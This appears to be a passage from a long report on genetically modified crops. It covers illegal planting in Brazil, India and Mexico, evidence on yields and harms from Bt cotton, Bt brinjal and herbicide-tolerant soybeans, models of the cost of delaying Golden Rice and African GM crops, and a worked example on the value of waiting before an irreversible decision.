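Some GM maize got into Mexican fields anyway. In 2001 two Berkeley biologists, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, reported in *Nature* finding inserted genes in native maize in Oaxaca. The journal later said the evidence did not justify publication. A larger survey of Oaxaca fields in 2003–04 found no inserted genes, but other researchers found them in samples from 2001 and 2004. Together, the studies suggest that the genes were present in a few places at low levels. The likely source is imported grain, because kernels sold as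 food will grow if planted.

Peru's Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on planting GM crops in 2011 and extended it in 2021 to the end of 2035. The moratorium exempts laboratory research and grain for food and feed. The best-known evidence of GM crops getting into Peru's fields predates it. In 2007, the biologist Antonietta Gutiérrez reported GM maize in the Barranca valley, north of Lima. Peru has had nothing like Brazil's boom in illegal GM soybeans.

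### Why farmers defied some bans

Farmers broke bans when obeying them was expensive. Argentine GM soybeans suited southern Brazil and saved farmers money in the first season. American GM maize, bred for the Midwest, suits little of highland Mexico, and farmers elsewhere in the country can buy good conventional hybrids. Bayer told Malacara that the ban had not hurt the company because it had directed its Mexican research towards such hybrids (*La prohibición del maíz transgénico no frenó a Bayer en México*, 2026). Peru grows few soybeans, so its farmers had less to gain from the most successful GM crop.

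Being able to copy the seed mattered too, as it does with open-weight AI models, but farmers did not have to copy it themselves. Soybeans breed true, so Brazilian farmers needed smuggled seed only once. India's illegal cotton is mostly hybrid seed, which loses its vigour when replanted, so producers have to make millions of new packets every year. Police could in principle trace these packets, but a June 2025 seizure in Maharashtra that Subash mentions involved just over 700. State governments do most of the policing, and raiding a trade that so many voters use would be unpopular.

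Buyers' demand for non-GM crops could limit GM planting where the law did not. Paraná borders both Argentina and Paraguay and had easy access to smuggled seed, but it sold much of its soy to Europe. Its agribusiness groups supported the state's attempt to stay GM-free, whereas growers in Rio Grande do Sul opposed a similar attempt by their state. Federal courts later ruled that states had no power to declare themselves GM-free. In 2009, when planting had been legal for years, GM soybeans still covered only about 40 percent of Paraná's crop, compared with 60 to 65 percent nationally. Traders there and elsewhere used cheap test strips to separate GM from non-GM beans. Farmers told Franke and colleagues that they rarely received a higher price for non-GM soybeans, which made the arrangement fragile.

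Mexico and Peru also made their bans easier to keep by exempting grain. Mexico will harvest 23.5 million tonnes of maize in 2026 and use 48.2 million, according to El Economista's *México aumenta importaciones de maíz tras disminución en superficie de cosecha* (2026), and most of its imports are GM maize from the United States. Livestock producers can therefore buy GM feed and have little reason to fight the planting ban. But the imports keep bringing viable GM seed into the country, so some leakage is almost certain.

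Timing also mattered. Mexico and Peru acted before GM crops were common in their fields, while Brazil's court order came at least a year after the first smuggled soybeans. By 2003 the Brazilian government could have enforced the ban only by destroying the harvests of thousands of farmers.

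## What happened where GM crops were grown?

Farmers in Brazil and India broke the law to get GM seed, so they clearly expected it to pay. Measuring how much it did pay is difficult, because GM and conventional fields usually differ in more than the inserted gene. The first farmers to buy an expensive new seed tend to be richer and more skilled, and would probably have had better harvests anyway, so comparing them with other farmers overstates the gene's benefit. Economists call this selection bias. The same farmers may also plant the costly seed on their best land and weed that land more carefully, which overstates the benefit further and is called cultivation bias.

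### The brinjal trial in Bangladesh

The strongest evidence comes from Bt brinjal, because researchers chose at random who would grow it. *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in north-western Bangladesh. Farmers in half the villages received a Bt variety, and the rest received the same local variety without the gene. Random assignment removed selection bias, and using the same variety ruled out breeding as an explanation for any differences.

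In the 2021 journal version, Bt brinjal raised yields by 51 percent, mainly because borers spoiled fewer fruits. It cut pesticide costs by 37.5 percent, compared with 47 percent in the 2019 paper. Among people who already had chronic conditions consistent with pesticide poisoning, those in the Bt group were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report symptoms of poisoning. The trial thus found a health gain for people who spray brinjal, whereas India's reviews of the same gene had concentrated on people who eat it.

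The farmers knew which seed they had, so some may have looked after the Bt plants better. They also reported their own symptoms. The trial lasted a single season, which was too short to show whether the borer would become resistant.

### Indian cotton in the good years

Nobody ran a trial like this on Indian cotton before farmers adopted Bt seed, so researchers had to rely on surveys. The best-known survey study, *Economic impacts and impact dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) cotton in India* (Kathage and Qaim, 2012), draws on four rounds of interviews with 533 farmers in four states between 2002 and 2008. It compares each farm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between farms, such as soil or the farmer's skill.

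Kathage and Qaim found that Bt seed raised yield per acre by 24 percent and profit by 50 percent. In 2006–2008, households that grew it also spent 18 percent more on consumption. *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security*, which used the same surveys, found that adopting households ate about 5 percent more calories on average than non-adopters.

Comparing a farm with itself does not remove cultivation bias, and the quality of ordinary cotton seed was also changing. *Yield and Economic Performance of Organic and Conventional Cotton-Based Farming Systems* reports smaller gains from a trial in India that grew Bt and ordinary cotton side by side. Bt yields were 16 percent higher in the first crop cycle and 14 percent higher in the second, while the margin over costs was 17 percent higher and then only 2 percent higher. The paper suggests that ordinary cotton did badly in Kathage and Qaim's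 survey partly because seed producers had stopped maintaining it. However, a well-run trial plot suffers less insect damage than an ordinary farm, so the gene has less damage to prevent. A fair reading of the two studies is that Bt cotton raised yields on ordinary farms by 15 to 24 percent before 2008.

### The average of 147 studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) is the source of the most quoted figures on GM crops. It pooled 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton and found that GM seed had on average raised yields by 22 percent and profits by 68 percent, and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. These averages combine two traits with quite different effects. The brackets below give the range within which the true average probably lies.

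| Outcome | Insect-resistant crops | Herbicide-tolerant crops |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% (18 to 31) | +9% (2 to 17) |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% (−52 to −31) | +2% (−20 to +25) |
| Pesticide cost | −43% (−52 to −35) | −25% (−34 to −17) |
| Farmer's profit | +69% (46 to 91) | +64% (−25 to +153) |

Herbicide-tolerant crops let farmers switch to glyphosate, which was cheaper, but did not reduce the amount of chemicals they used. The effect on profit is too uncertain to rule out a loss. Yield gains from GM crops were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, probably because smallholders in the tropics lose more of their crop to insects.

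Klümper and Qaim checked for several kinds of bias. Industry-funded studies did not report significantly larger yield gains than other studies. Studies in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other publications, which could mean that journals prefer impressive results. Klümper and Qaim respond that they included unpublished studies, but this cannot correct for results that nobody wrote up. They also could not give more weight to the more precise studies, because many did not report how precise they were.

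A more serious limitation is that most of the pooled studies of insect-resistant crops in developing countries are about Indian Bt cotton and none covers the northern cotton states, as the statistician Ian Plewis points out in *Adopting Hybrid Bt Cotton* (2019). The average for developing countries therefore depends heavily on one crop in one country during that crop's best years.

### How the insects came back

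Keshav Kranthi, the cotton scientist who had supported Bt brinjal, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone published a much less favourable assessment of twenty years of Indian data in *Nature Plants* in 2020. Stone explains their reasoning in *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*. India's cotton yields jumped in 2003 and 2004, but most farmers adopted Bt seed only between 2005 and 2007, when yields rose slightly. Farmers were also spraying more insecticide during the jump, which makes little sense if Bt plants had caused it. The jump coincided most closely with heavier fertiliser use, and next most closely with new insecticides.

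Bt seed reduced spraying, but only briefly. Aphids and other sap-sucking insects, which the Bt protein does not control, multiplied on the heavily fertilised plants. The pink bollworm, one of the two caterpillars the seed was meant to control, became resistant. By 2020 yields had not improved for 13 years and farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton. Stone does not call the seed a disaster, and he says in Washington University's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India* (2020) that it had controlled the American bollworm from the beginning.

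According to ISAAA's *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020), Matin Qaim replied in the same journal that farm surveys are more precise than national statistics for the years up to 2008. His own surveys showed that the quantity of insecticide used fell by more than 40 percent. Mayee, Choudhary and Suresh, of the South Asia Biotechnology Centre in New Delhi, called Kranthi and Stone's conclusions biased.

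Much of the dispute arises because the researchers were answering different questions. Qaim asked how much more a farm harvested with Bt seed than without it, while Kranthi and Stone asked why the whole country's yield rose. India's cotton yield went from about 300 kilograms of lint a hectare in 2002 to about 550 in 2007. Even if every farmer had planted Bt seed, a 24 percent gain on 300 kilograms would be 72 kilograms, less than a third of that rise. Fertiliser, new insecticides and other changes must therefore account for most of the rise, but Qaim's estimate of the gain on each farm can still be right.

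Bt seed might also be partly responsible for the increase in fertiliser use. Plewis notes that farmers may use the money they save on insecticide to buy other inputs, so a study that treats fertiliser as a separate cause can understate the seed's effect. But this cannot explain the jump of 2003 and 2004, when few farmers had Bt seed.

Plewis's own study compared trends before and after Bt cotton arrived in three northern Indian states, Haryana, Punjab and Rajasthan. He found that insecticide took a smaller share of farmers' costs in all three, but that yields rose only in Rajasthan. Many northern farmers switched to hybrid cotton and Bt cotton at the same time, so even Rajasthan's gain may come partly from the hybrids.

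The best farm data for later years come from Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*. He had worked with Qaim on some of the favourable early studies. He surveyed 320 randomly chosen households in the Ballari district of Karnataka four times between 2012 and 2017. Farms that planted more of their land with Bt cotton had neither higher yields nor higher profits per acre. In two of the four seasons, the average plot made a loss once he counted the family's own labour as a cost. The pink bollworm was so bad in 2015 that many farmers stopped spraying because they thought the crop was lost. The average yield that season was 380 kilograms an acre, down from 976 two years earlier.

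Subramanian does not claim his results show cause and effect. Every cotton plot in his survey was Bt, so he could not compare Bt cotton with ordinary cotton, which might have done even worse. Unlike Kranthi and Stone's figures, his show no steady rise in pesticide costs, but all three agree that yields stopped rising and that the pink bollworm came back. Subramanian also cites studies from China that found lasting benefits from the same trait, so resistance did not have to wipe out the gains.

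Campaigners also claimed that Bt cotton drove Indian farmers to suicide. India's cotton districts were already known for debt and suicide in the late 1990s, before the seed was on sale. The national crime records bureau counted between 16,000 and 18,300 farmer suicides every year from 2001 to 2009, with no clear upward trend as Bt cotton spread. National totals could hide a rise in particular districts, but Plewis found no evidence that Bt cotton had increased the suicide rate.

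### Soybeans and maize

Herbicide-tolerant soybeans cover far more land than Bt cotton, but researchers have studied their effects on farmers less. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that the soybeans cut weed-control costs by $6 to $34 a hectare, depending on the country. In Argentina, most of the benefit came from a second crop that farmers could now sow after wheat, which was worth $211 a hectare, compared with a saving of about $22 a hectare on weed control.

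Brookes, who works for the British consultancy PG Economics, estimates that farmers gained $384.9 billion from all GM crops between 1996 and 2024, with 52 percent going to developing countries. He modelled this total by applying gains from studies he considers representative to each year's planted area, yields and prices. The Indian cotton studies he cites date from 2004 to 2012, before the worst of the pink bollworm's return, so his figure for India is probably too high. He also argues that farmers would have given up GM seed if it no longer paid. That argument is good where farmers can still buy conventional seed, but most Indian cotton growers no longer can.

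Surveys in four Philippine provinces found that Bt maize raised farm productivity by an average of 30 percent. The economist Cesar Quicoy described them at a 2026 event that ISAAA organised with the seed industry. The gain is larger than Brookes's long-run average for insect-resistant maize in any country, which ranges from 5 to 24 percent. Selection bias may explain part of the difference, although newer seed that also tolerates herbicide could have contributed. In China, GM maize disappointed in some early trial regions, but a 2026 study cited by Brookes reported less pest damage, less yield loss and lower pesticide use from commercial planting in the north-east.

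For South Africa's smallholders, the price of seed mattered as much as the yield. Early studies of Bt cotton and maize suggested that better harvests and insecticide savings more than covered the cost of the seed. But Rock, Schnurr and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond the Genome* that subsidies and preferential deals had helped produce those results, and that many farmers could not afford the seed once they ended. In 2008 Bt maize seed cost five times as much as the certified variety that smallholders usually bought, and by 2019 GM maize seed cost ten times as much. A Bt gene only prevents insect damage, so a family that pays this price in a season with few stalk borers gets almost no benefit.

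### Burkina Faso's short fibres

Burkina Faso was the first African country where smallholders were the main growers of a GM crop. Monsanto and the national research institute bred Bt genes into local cotton varieties, and farmers began planting the new varieties commercially in 2008. The crop spread fast because cotton companies distribute the seed and buy the harvest. By 2013 about 70 percent of the country's cotton was Bt, and at the peak nearly 150,000 households grew it.

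The insect protection in Burkina Faso's Bt cotton worked, but the fibre was too short. The cotton companies wanted fibres of 27 to 29 millimetres, and the Bt cotton tended to give 25 to 27, according to *Burkina Faso puts GM cotton on hold*, published by Alliance for Science, a group that supports GM crops. The gins also got less lint out of each boll. Luna and Dowd-Uribe, who researched in the country for more than a decade, put the companies' losses at $76 million in The Conversation's *How power shaped the success story of genetically modified cotton*.

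The cotton industry demanded about 50 billion CFA francs in compensation from Monsanto, according to *Le coton Bt et nous*, a report by COPAGEN, a West African coalition that opposes GM crops. In 2016 the government and the cotton companies returned to conventional cotton. An official at Sofitex, the largest of the companies, called this a "tactical withdrawal" and said the country might return to GM cotton if Monsanto solved the problem, according to AFP's *Top African producer bans GM cotton* (2016).

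It is still unclear how much farmers gained. The contract that set Monsanto's royalty assumed that Bt seed raised yields by 30 percent. Luna and Dowd-Uribe report that actual gains were less than half of early projections and varied widely. Poorer farmers used less fertiliser, and some had to pay for seed a second time when the first planting did not germinate. A critical study described in Financial Afrik's *Burkina Faso le coton OGM file de la mauvaise laine* (2017) found that Bt cotton yielded 7 percent less than ordinary cotton and earned farmers 14 percent less. Supporters' studies reported large gains, but Monsanto paid for the evaluations, and some of them omitted results for conventional cotton. Some farmers later asked for Bt cotton back, so it must have suited at least part of the country.

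Officials in the cotton industry had known about the problem with fibre length since 2006, two years before the launch. Biosafety reviewers would not have caught it, because they looked for toxic proteins, the spread of genes and harm to other insects, not commercial problems. The people who could have raised it depended on Monsanto's money or hoped to work for the company. Farmers in other countries grew Bt cotton without this trouble, so the fault was probably in how breeders had moved the genes into the local varieties.

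The mistake was expensive but reversible. The companies controlled the seed supply, so they could stop the planting of GM crops by handing out different seed. Brazil's government could never have done this with the smuggled soybeans grown there. The companies' control also meant that farmers had no say in the decision.

### Weeds and rivers

Glyphosate-tolerant crops encouraged many farmers to rely on one weedkiller, and weeds adapted as scientists had expected. Brookes counted 62 weed species worldwide resistant to glyphosate in May 2026. Farmers in the Americas now add other weedkillers, buy seed that tolerates several, or go back to ploughing, so weed control in GM crops costs more than it did in the early 2000s.

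Brookes notes that 176 weed species resist another group of herbicides, commonly used on conventional soybeans, and he cites American research showing that herbicide resistance has not accelerated overall since GM crops arrived. So GM seed did not create herbicide resistance, but it hastened resistance to a particularly useful weedkiller. According to *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, a 2016 review by the US National Academy of Sciences found little evidence that GM crops had damaged the environment, but described resistant weeds as a major problem for farmers.

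The most serious harm that researchers have linked to a GM crop is in Brazil. In *Down the River* (2023), the economists Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares studied newborns' health as glyphosate use grew with GM soybeans. The crop spread most where soil and climate suited it. The economists compared birth outcomes in municipalities downstream of those areas with outcomes upstream, where people share the regional economy but not the run-off.

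Infant deaths rose downstream. The effect was stronger where heavy rain fell in the spraying season and where soil washes away easily, as expected if water carried the chemical. The economists estimate that there were about 500 additional infant deaths a year, which raised the infant death rate in the affected municipalities by roughly 5 percent.

The study did not measure glyphosate in drinking water, and the same rain could have carried other farm chemicals into the rivers. But the upstream comparison rules out many other explanations, such as changes in income or health care that came with the soybean boom. Other researchers should repeat the work with water samples, but an estimate this large already justifies testing rivers in soybean regions. The monitoring that CTNBio required of Monsanto did not cover the water or the people who drank it.

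If the estimate is right, the Brazilian deaths came from how farmers grew the soybeans, not from people eating them. The same amount of glyphosate around a conventional crop would be just as dangerous, but farmers could not have sprayed it on growing soybeans that lacked the gene.

### Eating GM food

No major scientific body has found evidence that eating an approved GM crop has made people ill. For its 2016 review, the US academy compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM ingredients since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no differences attributable to GM food. Health officials tested blood from Americans who believed StarLink maize had given them allergic reactions, and found no sign of allergy to its protein. Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines, told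 ISAAA's 2026 event that research from 2016 to 2025 had not found harm either.

Comparing whole countries would miss a small effect, or one limited to people who eat a GM staple at every meal, as many South Africans do. But GM maize has been a daily food there for over twenty years, so a large effect would probably have shown up by now.

### Feared harms and actual harms

| Harm | What happened | Did safety reviewers look for it? |
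|---|---|---|
| Illness from eating GM food | No evidence of any | Yes |
| Genes spreading to wild or traditional plants | Low levels in some Mexican maize, with no proven damage | Yes |
| Insects becoming resistant | Pink bollworm in India, with heavy losses in some seasons | Yes, but the remedy failed |
| Weeds becoming resistant | Glyphosate resistance in 62 species, not all of it due to GM crops | Sometimes |
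| Dependence on seed companies | Little non-Bt cotton seed left in India, and costly maize seed in South Africa | Rarely |
| Herbicide in rivers | An estimated 500 infant deaths a year in Brazil | No |
| Poor fibre | $76 million in losses in Burkina Faso | No |

Critics worried most about food safety and gene flow, and reviewers tested for both. The public record on these is good, although few countries have monitored them closely. The worst damage came from how farmers used the seed over many seasons, such as spraying the same herbicide every year or planting entire fields with Bt cotton. Feeding studies and small field trials could not have revealed this damage because it developed only after several years of use on millions of hectares.

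Scientists foresaw resistance, and India required cotton growers to plant a refuge to delay it. But a smallholder who planted one gave up part of the harvest for a benefit shared with every cotton farmer in the district, and most did not plant one.

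## What did refusal and delay cost?

Researchers could measure the harvests of farmers who planted GM seed, but in a country that refused the seed, economists have to model the forgone benefit, which is what people would have gained from using the crop. The claim that opposition to Golden Rice led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India comes from one such model.

### How to count a gain that never happened

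The calculation starts with the gain per user, such as the extra maize from each hectare, estimated from trials or from farmers' results abroad. The modeller then estimates an adoption curve, which shows how many farmers would have used the seed each year if it had been allowed. New seed usually spreads slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. Multiplying the gain per user by the number of users gives each year's benefit. Economists use a discount rate to give later benefits less weight, then add up the years.

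A delay shifts the whole stream of benefits to a later date. Suppose the benefits would continue indefinitely and are worth B in total if they start now. If they start T years later, they are worth B × e^(−rT), where r is the discount rate, so the delay costs B × (1 − e^(−rT)). At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a ten-year delay costs about 26 percent of B.

The arithmetic is easy, but B and T depend on guesses about when the crop would have been ready, how many people would have used it, and whether the problem it addresses would have stayed as bad without it.

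### Golden Rice in India

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) applied this method to India. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes infections such as measles more dangerous. Wesseler and Zilberman measured this harm in life-years, meaning years of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and assumed that farmers could have had Golden Rice in 2002.

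| Step | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Lost to vitamin A deficiency in India each year | 2.3 million |
| Saved by Golden Rice each year | 204,000 |
| Lost through ten years' delay | 2.04 million |
| The same loss, discounted at 3 percent | 1.42 million |

The paper describes the 1.42 million as lost over the past decade, which is misleading. The figure is the difference in total benefits between starting in 2002 and starting in 2012, assuming the benefits continue forever. Because seed takes time to spread, part of the loss falls after 2012.

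The result depends mostly on the figure of 204,000 life-years lost per year, which comes from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study. In that scenario, the rice prevents about 9 percent of the damage. In the optimistic scenario, the rice is worth nearly seven times as much. The result also depends heavily on the starting date, because each year that the rice was not ready reduces the undiscounted loss by about 204,000 life-years. Publicity and plant breeding have little effect, since they cost about $20 million against benefits of $2.8 billion.

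Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Assuming an even chance that the fears were unfounded and an expected wait of ten years to find out, they arrived at a figure of at least $1.7 billion, which they treat as a measure of the opponents' power. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the life-years figure to argue that the opponents should answer for the victims.

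### Was the rice ready?

Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, dispute the starting date. Golden Rice reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in January 2001, but in a type of rice grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into varieties that suit Asian fields. They first harvested Golden Rice outdoors in 2004, and by 2008 they were testing nine versions, each with the genes inserted at a different place. Fourteen years after the seed arrived, the best lines still yielded less than the same varieties without the added genes, so few farmers would choose them. Stone and Glover add that India was not close to releasing the rice in 2016.

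Wesseler and Zilberman blame regulation. By their account, the project formed a partnership with the seed company Syngenta in 2000 because it needed help with safety dossiers. Regulators also preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that scientists use to identify successful insertions, and removing these genes took substantial time. Regulation may also have worsened the yield problem. If breeders need a permit for every outdoor test, they can try fewer insertions and will take longer to discover that one is bad. Neither paper measures how long this delayed the project.

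Stone and Glover have the better case for the years the estimate covers, 2002 to 2012, because Golden Rice was still being bred then and the early versions contained much less beta carotene than later ones. But in 2017 developers applied to regulators in the Philippines and Bangladesh, and they then faced years of delay and a lawsuit. Opponents and slow officials bear much more responsibility for the delay since 2017 than for the 1.4 million life-years in the estimate.

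### Other sources of vitamin A

The model also assumes that India's vitamin A deficiency would never improve without Golden Rice. Stone and Glover point out that in the Philippines, the share of children with the deficiency fell from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008. The government had handed out supplements, taught nutrition and required companies to add vitamin A to common foods. If India's burden fell by the same proportion, Golden Rice would save about 77,000 life-years a year instead of 204,000.

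Golden Rice might also do less for the children who need it most. The body needs fat to absorb vitamin A, and poor children eat little fat. In the best-known feeding study, children ate balanced meals that got a fifth of their energy from fat. The journal retracted the study in 2015 over breaches of research ethics. The rice institute said in 2014 that nobody had yet shown that eating the rice daily helps people with vitamin A deficiency.

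Wesseler and Zilberman reply that supplements, fortified foods and better diets had been available for many years without solving the problem. The rice institute argued that such programmes may not reach remote areas. Both points have some merit, since even 15 percent of Filipino children is a large number. These points support using Golden Rice as an addition to other programmes, for the children they miss, which is a smaller benefit than the one in the model.

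Those children would also have to get the rice. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, object that many economic analyses assume they would. Many of the families at risk do not grow rice, or are unlikely to choose the varieties that carry the trait. According to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, Stone and Glover interviewed more than 115 farmers in one of the main Philippine rice regions, and Stone concluded that there was no clear route from the seed to poor children. The best reply is that a scenario in which the rice prevents only 9 percent of the damage already leaves out most of these children. But the 9 percent is still an assumption, because no country had sold the rice when the study appeared.

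### Maize, bananas and cowpeas in Africa

Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, modelled three crops that farmers were waiting for. They assumed farmers would plant each one on 40 percent of that crop's area after 20 years. The estimates include gains to farmers, lower prices for consumers and fewer stunted children.

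| Country and crop | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, disease-resistant banana | $57–97 million | $479–819 million |
| Kenya, Bt maize | $22–50 million | $184–419 million |
| Nigeria, Bt cowpea | $33–47 million | $279–392 million |
| Niger, Bt cowpea | $15 million | $124–126 million |
| Benin, Bt cowpea | $2 million | $17–20 million |

The ranges come from two ways of estimating how far extra food reduces stunting. One assumes that 10 percent more calories means 10 percent less stunting. The other uses earlier research on what has reduced child undernutrition in practice, and for Kenya it gives a health benefit about a tenth as large. The estimated deaths vary similarly, with Wesseler and colleagues calculating that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting Bt maize in 2006. Delay therefore probably led to deaths, but the range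 is too wide to establish how many.

Changing the adoption ceiling affected the number of deaths much more than changing how fast farmers reached it. Nobody can observe that ceiling before a crop is on sale.

### Kenya's 4.1 billion shillings a year

More recently, *Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya* (Kovak, Ochugboju and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a five-year delay to three GM crops cost the country $157 million, or about 20 billion shillings (4.1 billion shillings a year).

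The study's supporters mostly develop or promote GM crops, according to Alliance for Science's *Price of fear* (2024). They were the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours modern farming technology; ISAAA; the International Potato Center, which is developing the GM potato in the study; and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), which leads the Bt maize project, and its biotechnology forum. Some of the study's authors work for these organisations.

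Of the $157 million, $89 million is the estimated cost of a possible future delay to the potato, which its developers do not expect to release until 2028. The rest, $67 million for maize and $1.2 million for cotton, comes to about 1.8 billion shillings a year. However, in Citizen Digital's *Kenya loses Ksh.20B in five years over delayed adoption of GMO crops*, an AATF manager describes the whole sum as money that could have bought maize for 1.5 million people.

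For the maize figure, Kovak and colleagues assume that Bt seed raises yields by 10.3 percent and that farmers eventually plant it on 60 percent of Kenya's maize area. The delay costs $14 million in their low case, with a 7.5 percent gain and 40 percent adoption, and $137 million in their high case. AATF's conventional drought-tolerant hybrids, which farmers can already buy, have reached 39 percent adoption in Kenya, so the low case looks more realistic than the middle one.

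It is also uncertain when Kenyan farmers could have had Bt maize. Kovak and colleagues say 2019, while Wesseler and colleagues, relying on the developers' own plans, say 2006.

The study may understate the loss because it assumes the crop will be used for the same number of years with or without the delay. The estimated loss therefore comes mainly from discounting the later benefits by 10 percent a year. But later harvests do not replace the maize that a family lost to stem borers in 2020.

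Some farmers would also lose from approval. The Bt gene protects poorly against the main stem borer of the Kenyan highlands, so farmers there might harvest little more and still get a lower price. Kenya did approve Bt cotton in 2020, but farmers still lack a cheap and reliable supply of the seed, and the study's central estimate is that the benefits will not cover the cost of developing it.

### What the models leave out

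None of these totals includes the damage to research. Kovak and colleagues say that Kenya's ban on GM food contributed to a fall in biotechnology funding and in the number of students choosing the field. They give no figures, but the effect is plausible, since few students would train for work that the government might forbid. Cameroon ran trials of GM cotton from 2012 to 2020, then stopped them when national priorities changed. The US agriculture department warned in December 2025 that the Philippines could lose progress on Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, according to the Manila Bulletin.

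Delay is harder on public institutes than on large companies. Kenya's rules give the biosafety authority 90 to 150 days to review a crop, but it has often taken far longer. A project that depends on a grant may run out of money, while a multinational can sell its seed elsewhere. Slow approval can therefore leave a country more dependent on foreign seed, which many opponents of GM crops wanted to prevent. China avoided this dependence in food and feed crops, but it was spending heavily on its own plant science.

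The maize estimates also leave out the possibility that the benefits of approval will shrink over time. They apply the same yield gain every year, although India's cotton growers lost much of their protection when the pink bollworm became resistant.

### Who gets the blame

Harm from approving a GM food is easier to trace than harm from refusing one. If people fall ill after eating an approved food, investigators can trace the product, the company and the official who signed the permit, and the patients can describe what happened to them. If an official refuses a crop that would have saved lives, researchers can use a model to estimate how many people died as a result, but nobody can identify them. A child with too little vitamin A who dies of measles, for example, might have died anyway, and the death certificate will list measles.

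Refusal also prevents people from collecting the evidence that would show it was a mistake. No Indian farmer could legally grow Bt brinjal, so officials never had to account for its results, good or bad. The best measure of what India's growers missed comes from the trial in Bangladesh.

An official who wants to keep the job therefore has good reason to wait. Wesseler and Zilberman note that decision-makers may care about re-election, budgets and administrative power as well as public health. In their model, doubts have the most influence just before a decision, when the answer seems close and waiting a little longer seems to do little harm. Opponents therefore gain by raising new concerns then, whether or not the concerns are sound.

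The harms of an approved crop can also be hard to see. Economists linked infant deaths to Brazil's GM soybeans, but they cannot identify the individual victims. Officials have most to fear from a sudden illness that doctors can link to one food, which may help explain why reviewers tested so carefully for toxic proteins and did not look at herbicide in the water.

Wesseler and Zilberman think regulators would be less cautious if an equally strong lobby publicised the cost of going without a crop. They believe this happened in the United States but not in Europe. Kenya's cost-of-delay study is an attempt to publicise that cost. Shortages, or the fear of them, have probably done more than such publicity to change governments' minds, notably in Kenya and China.

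## How can a country weigh likely growth against an unlikely disaster?

The models of delay in Kenya and India add up what people lose while a government waits, but they mostly leave out the harm it might avoid by waiting. A country has to measure both in the same units to compare them. This is easier to show with invented numbers than with the real ones, which are disputed.

### A worked example

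Suppose a country can adopt a new technology that has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case it would bring in a total of 10% of a year's national income. Otherwise it brings in nothing and does irreversible damage equal to 60% of a year's national income. Adopting now is worth 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 60% = 3% of a year's national income on average, which is better than refusing for good (0%).

Waiting a year permanently reduces the gain from 10 units to 9. If tests during that year show whether the technology is harmful, the country adopts it only if it is harmless, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the tests reveal nothing, the country takes the same risk for a smaller gain, and the plan is worth 8.1 − 6 = 2.1.

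If the technology is harmful, a year of real testing has some chance s, between 0 and 1, of detecting the harm. Waiting is then worth 2.1 + 6s, which is more than 3 when s exceeds 0.15.

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 0 |
| Adopt now | 3 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 2.1 |
| Wait a year with a 15 percent chance of detecting the harm | 3 |
| Wait a year with a 50 percent chance | 5.1 |
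| Wait a year and learn the truth | 8.1 |

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let p be the chance that the technology is harmful, H the damage, c the benefit lost in each year of delay and D the number of years. Where adopting now would be better than refusing, delay pays if

s × p × H > (1 − p) × c × D.

The left side is the expected damage that testing prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to delay. In the example, every year of delay has to add 15 percentage points to the chance of detection, so a three-year delay is worthwhile only with at least a 45 percent chance. Even if detection were certain, a delay of more than about 6.7 years would be worse than adopting now.

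A discount rate of 10 percent, the rate in the Kenyan study of delayed GM crops, implies losing about a tenth of the benefit each year. If a year's delay cost only 0.3, roughly what a 3 percent rate implies, 4.5 points a year would be enough. Much of the disagreement about the cost of delay is therefore a disagreement about c.

A test can also reject a harmless technology. If it does so with probability f, waiting a year is worth 2.1 + 6s − 8.1f. A test that catches half of harmful technologies but also rejects three in ten harmless ones is worth 2.7, less than adopting without a test. The Philippine judges who treated disagreement among experts as a reason to stop a crop were using a test with a high f.

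### Why irreversible steps are worth delaying

The theory behind the example comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considered wilderness that nobody could restore after development. Someone who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping this option adds to the value of preservation, even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result.

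Economists call the addition quasi-option value, or the value of waiting. The OECD notes that it exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. Waiting therefore gains nothing if nobody will learn more in the meantime.

The value of waiting is easy to misread because economists measure it in two ways. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that environmental economists count what the decision-maker gains from learning if the step is postponed, while investment economists count the net gain from postponing it. In the example with full learning, the first figure is 8.1 − 2.1 = 6 and the second is 8.1 − 3 = 5.1. The gap matters more when tests are poor. With a 10 percent chance of detection, learning is worth 0.6 but delay loses 0.9, so the country should adopt now even though the first measure is positive.

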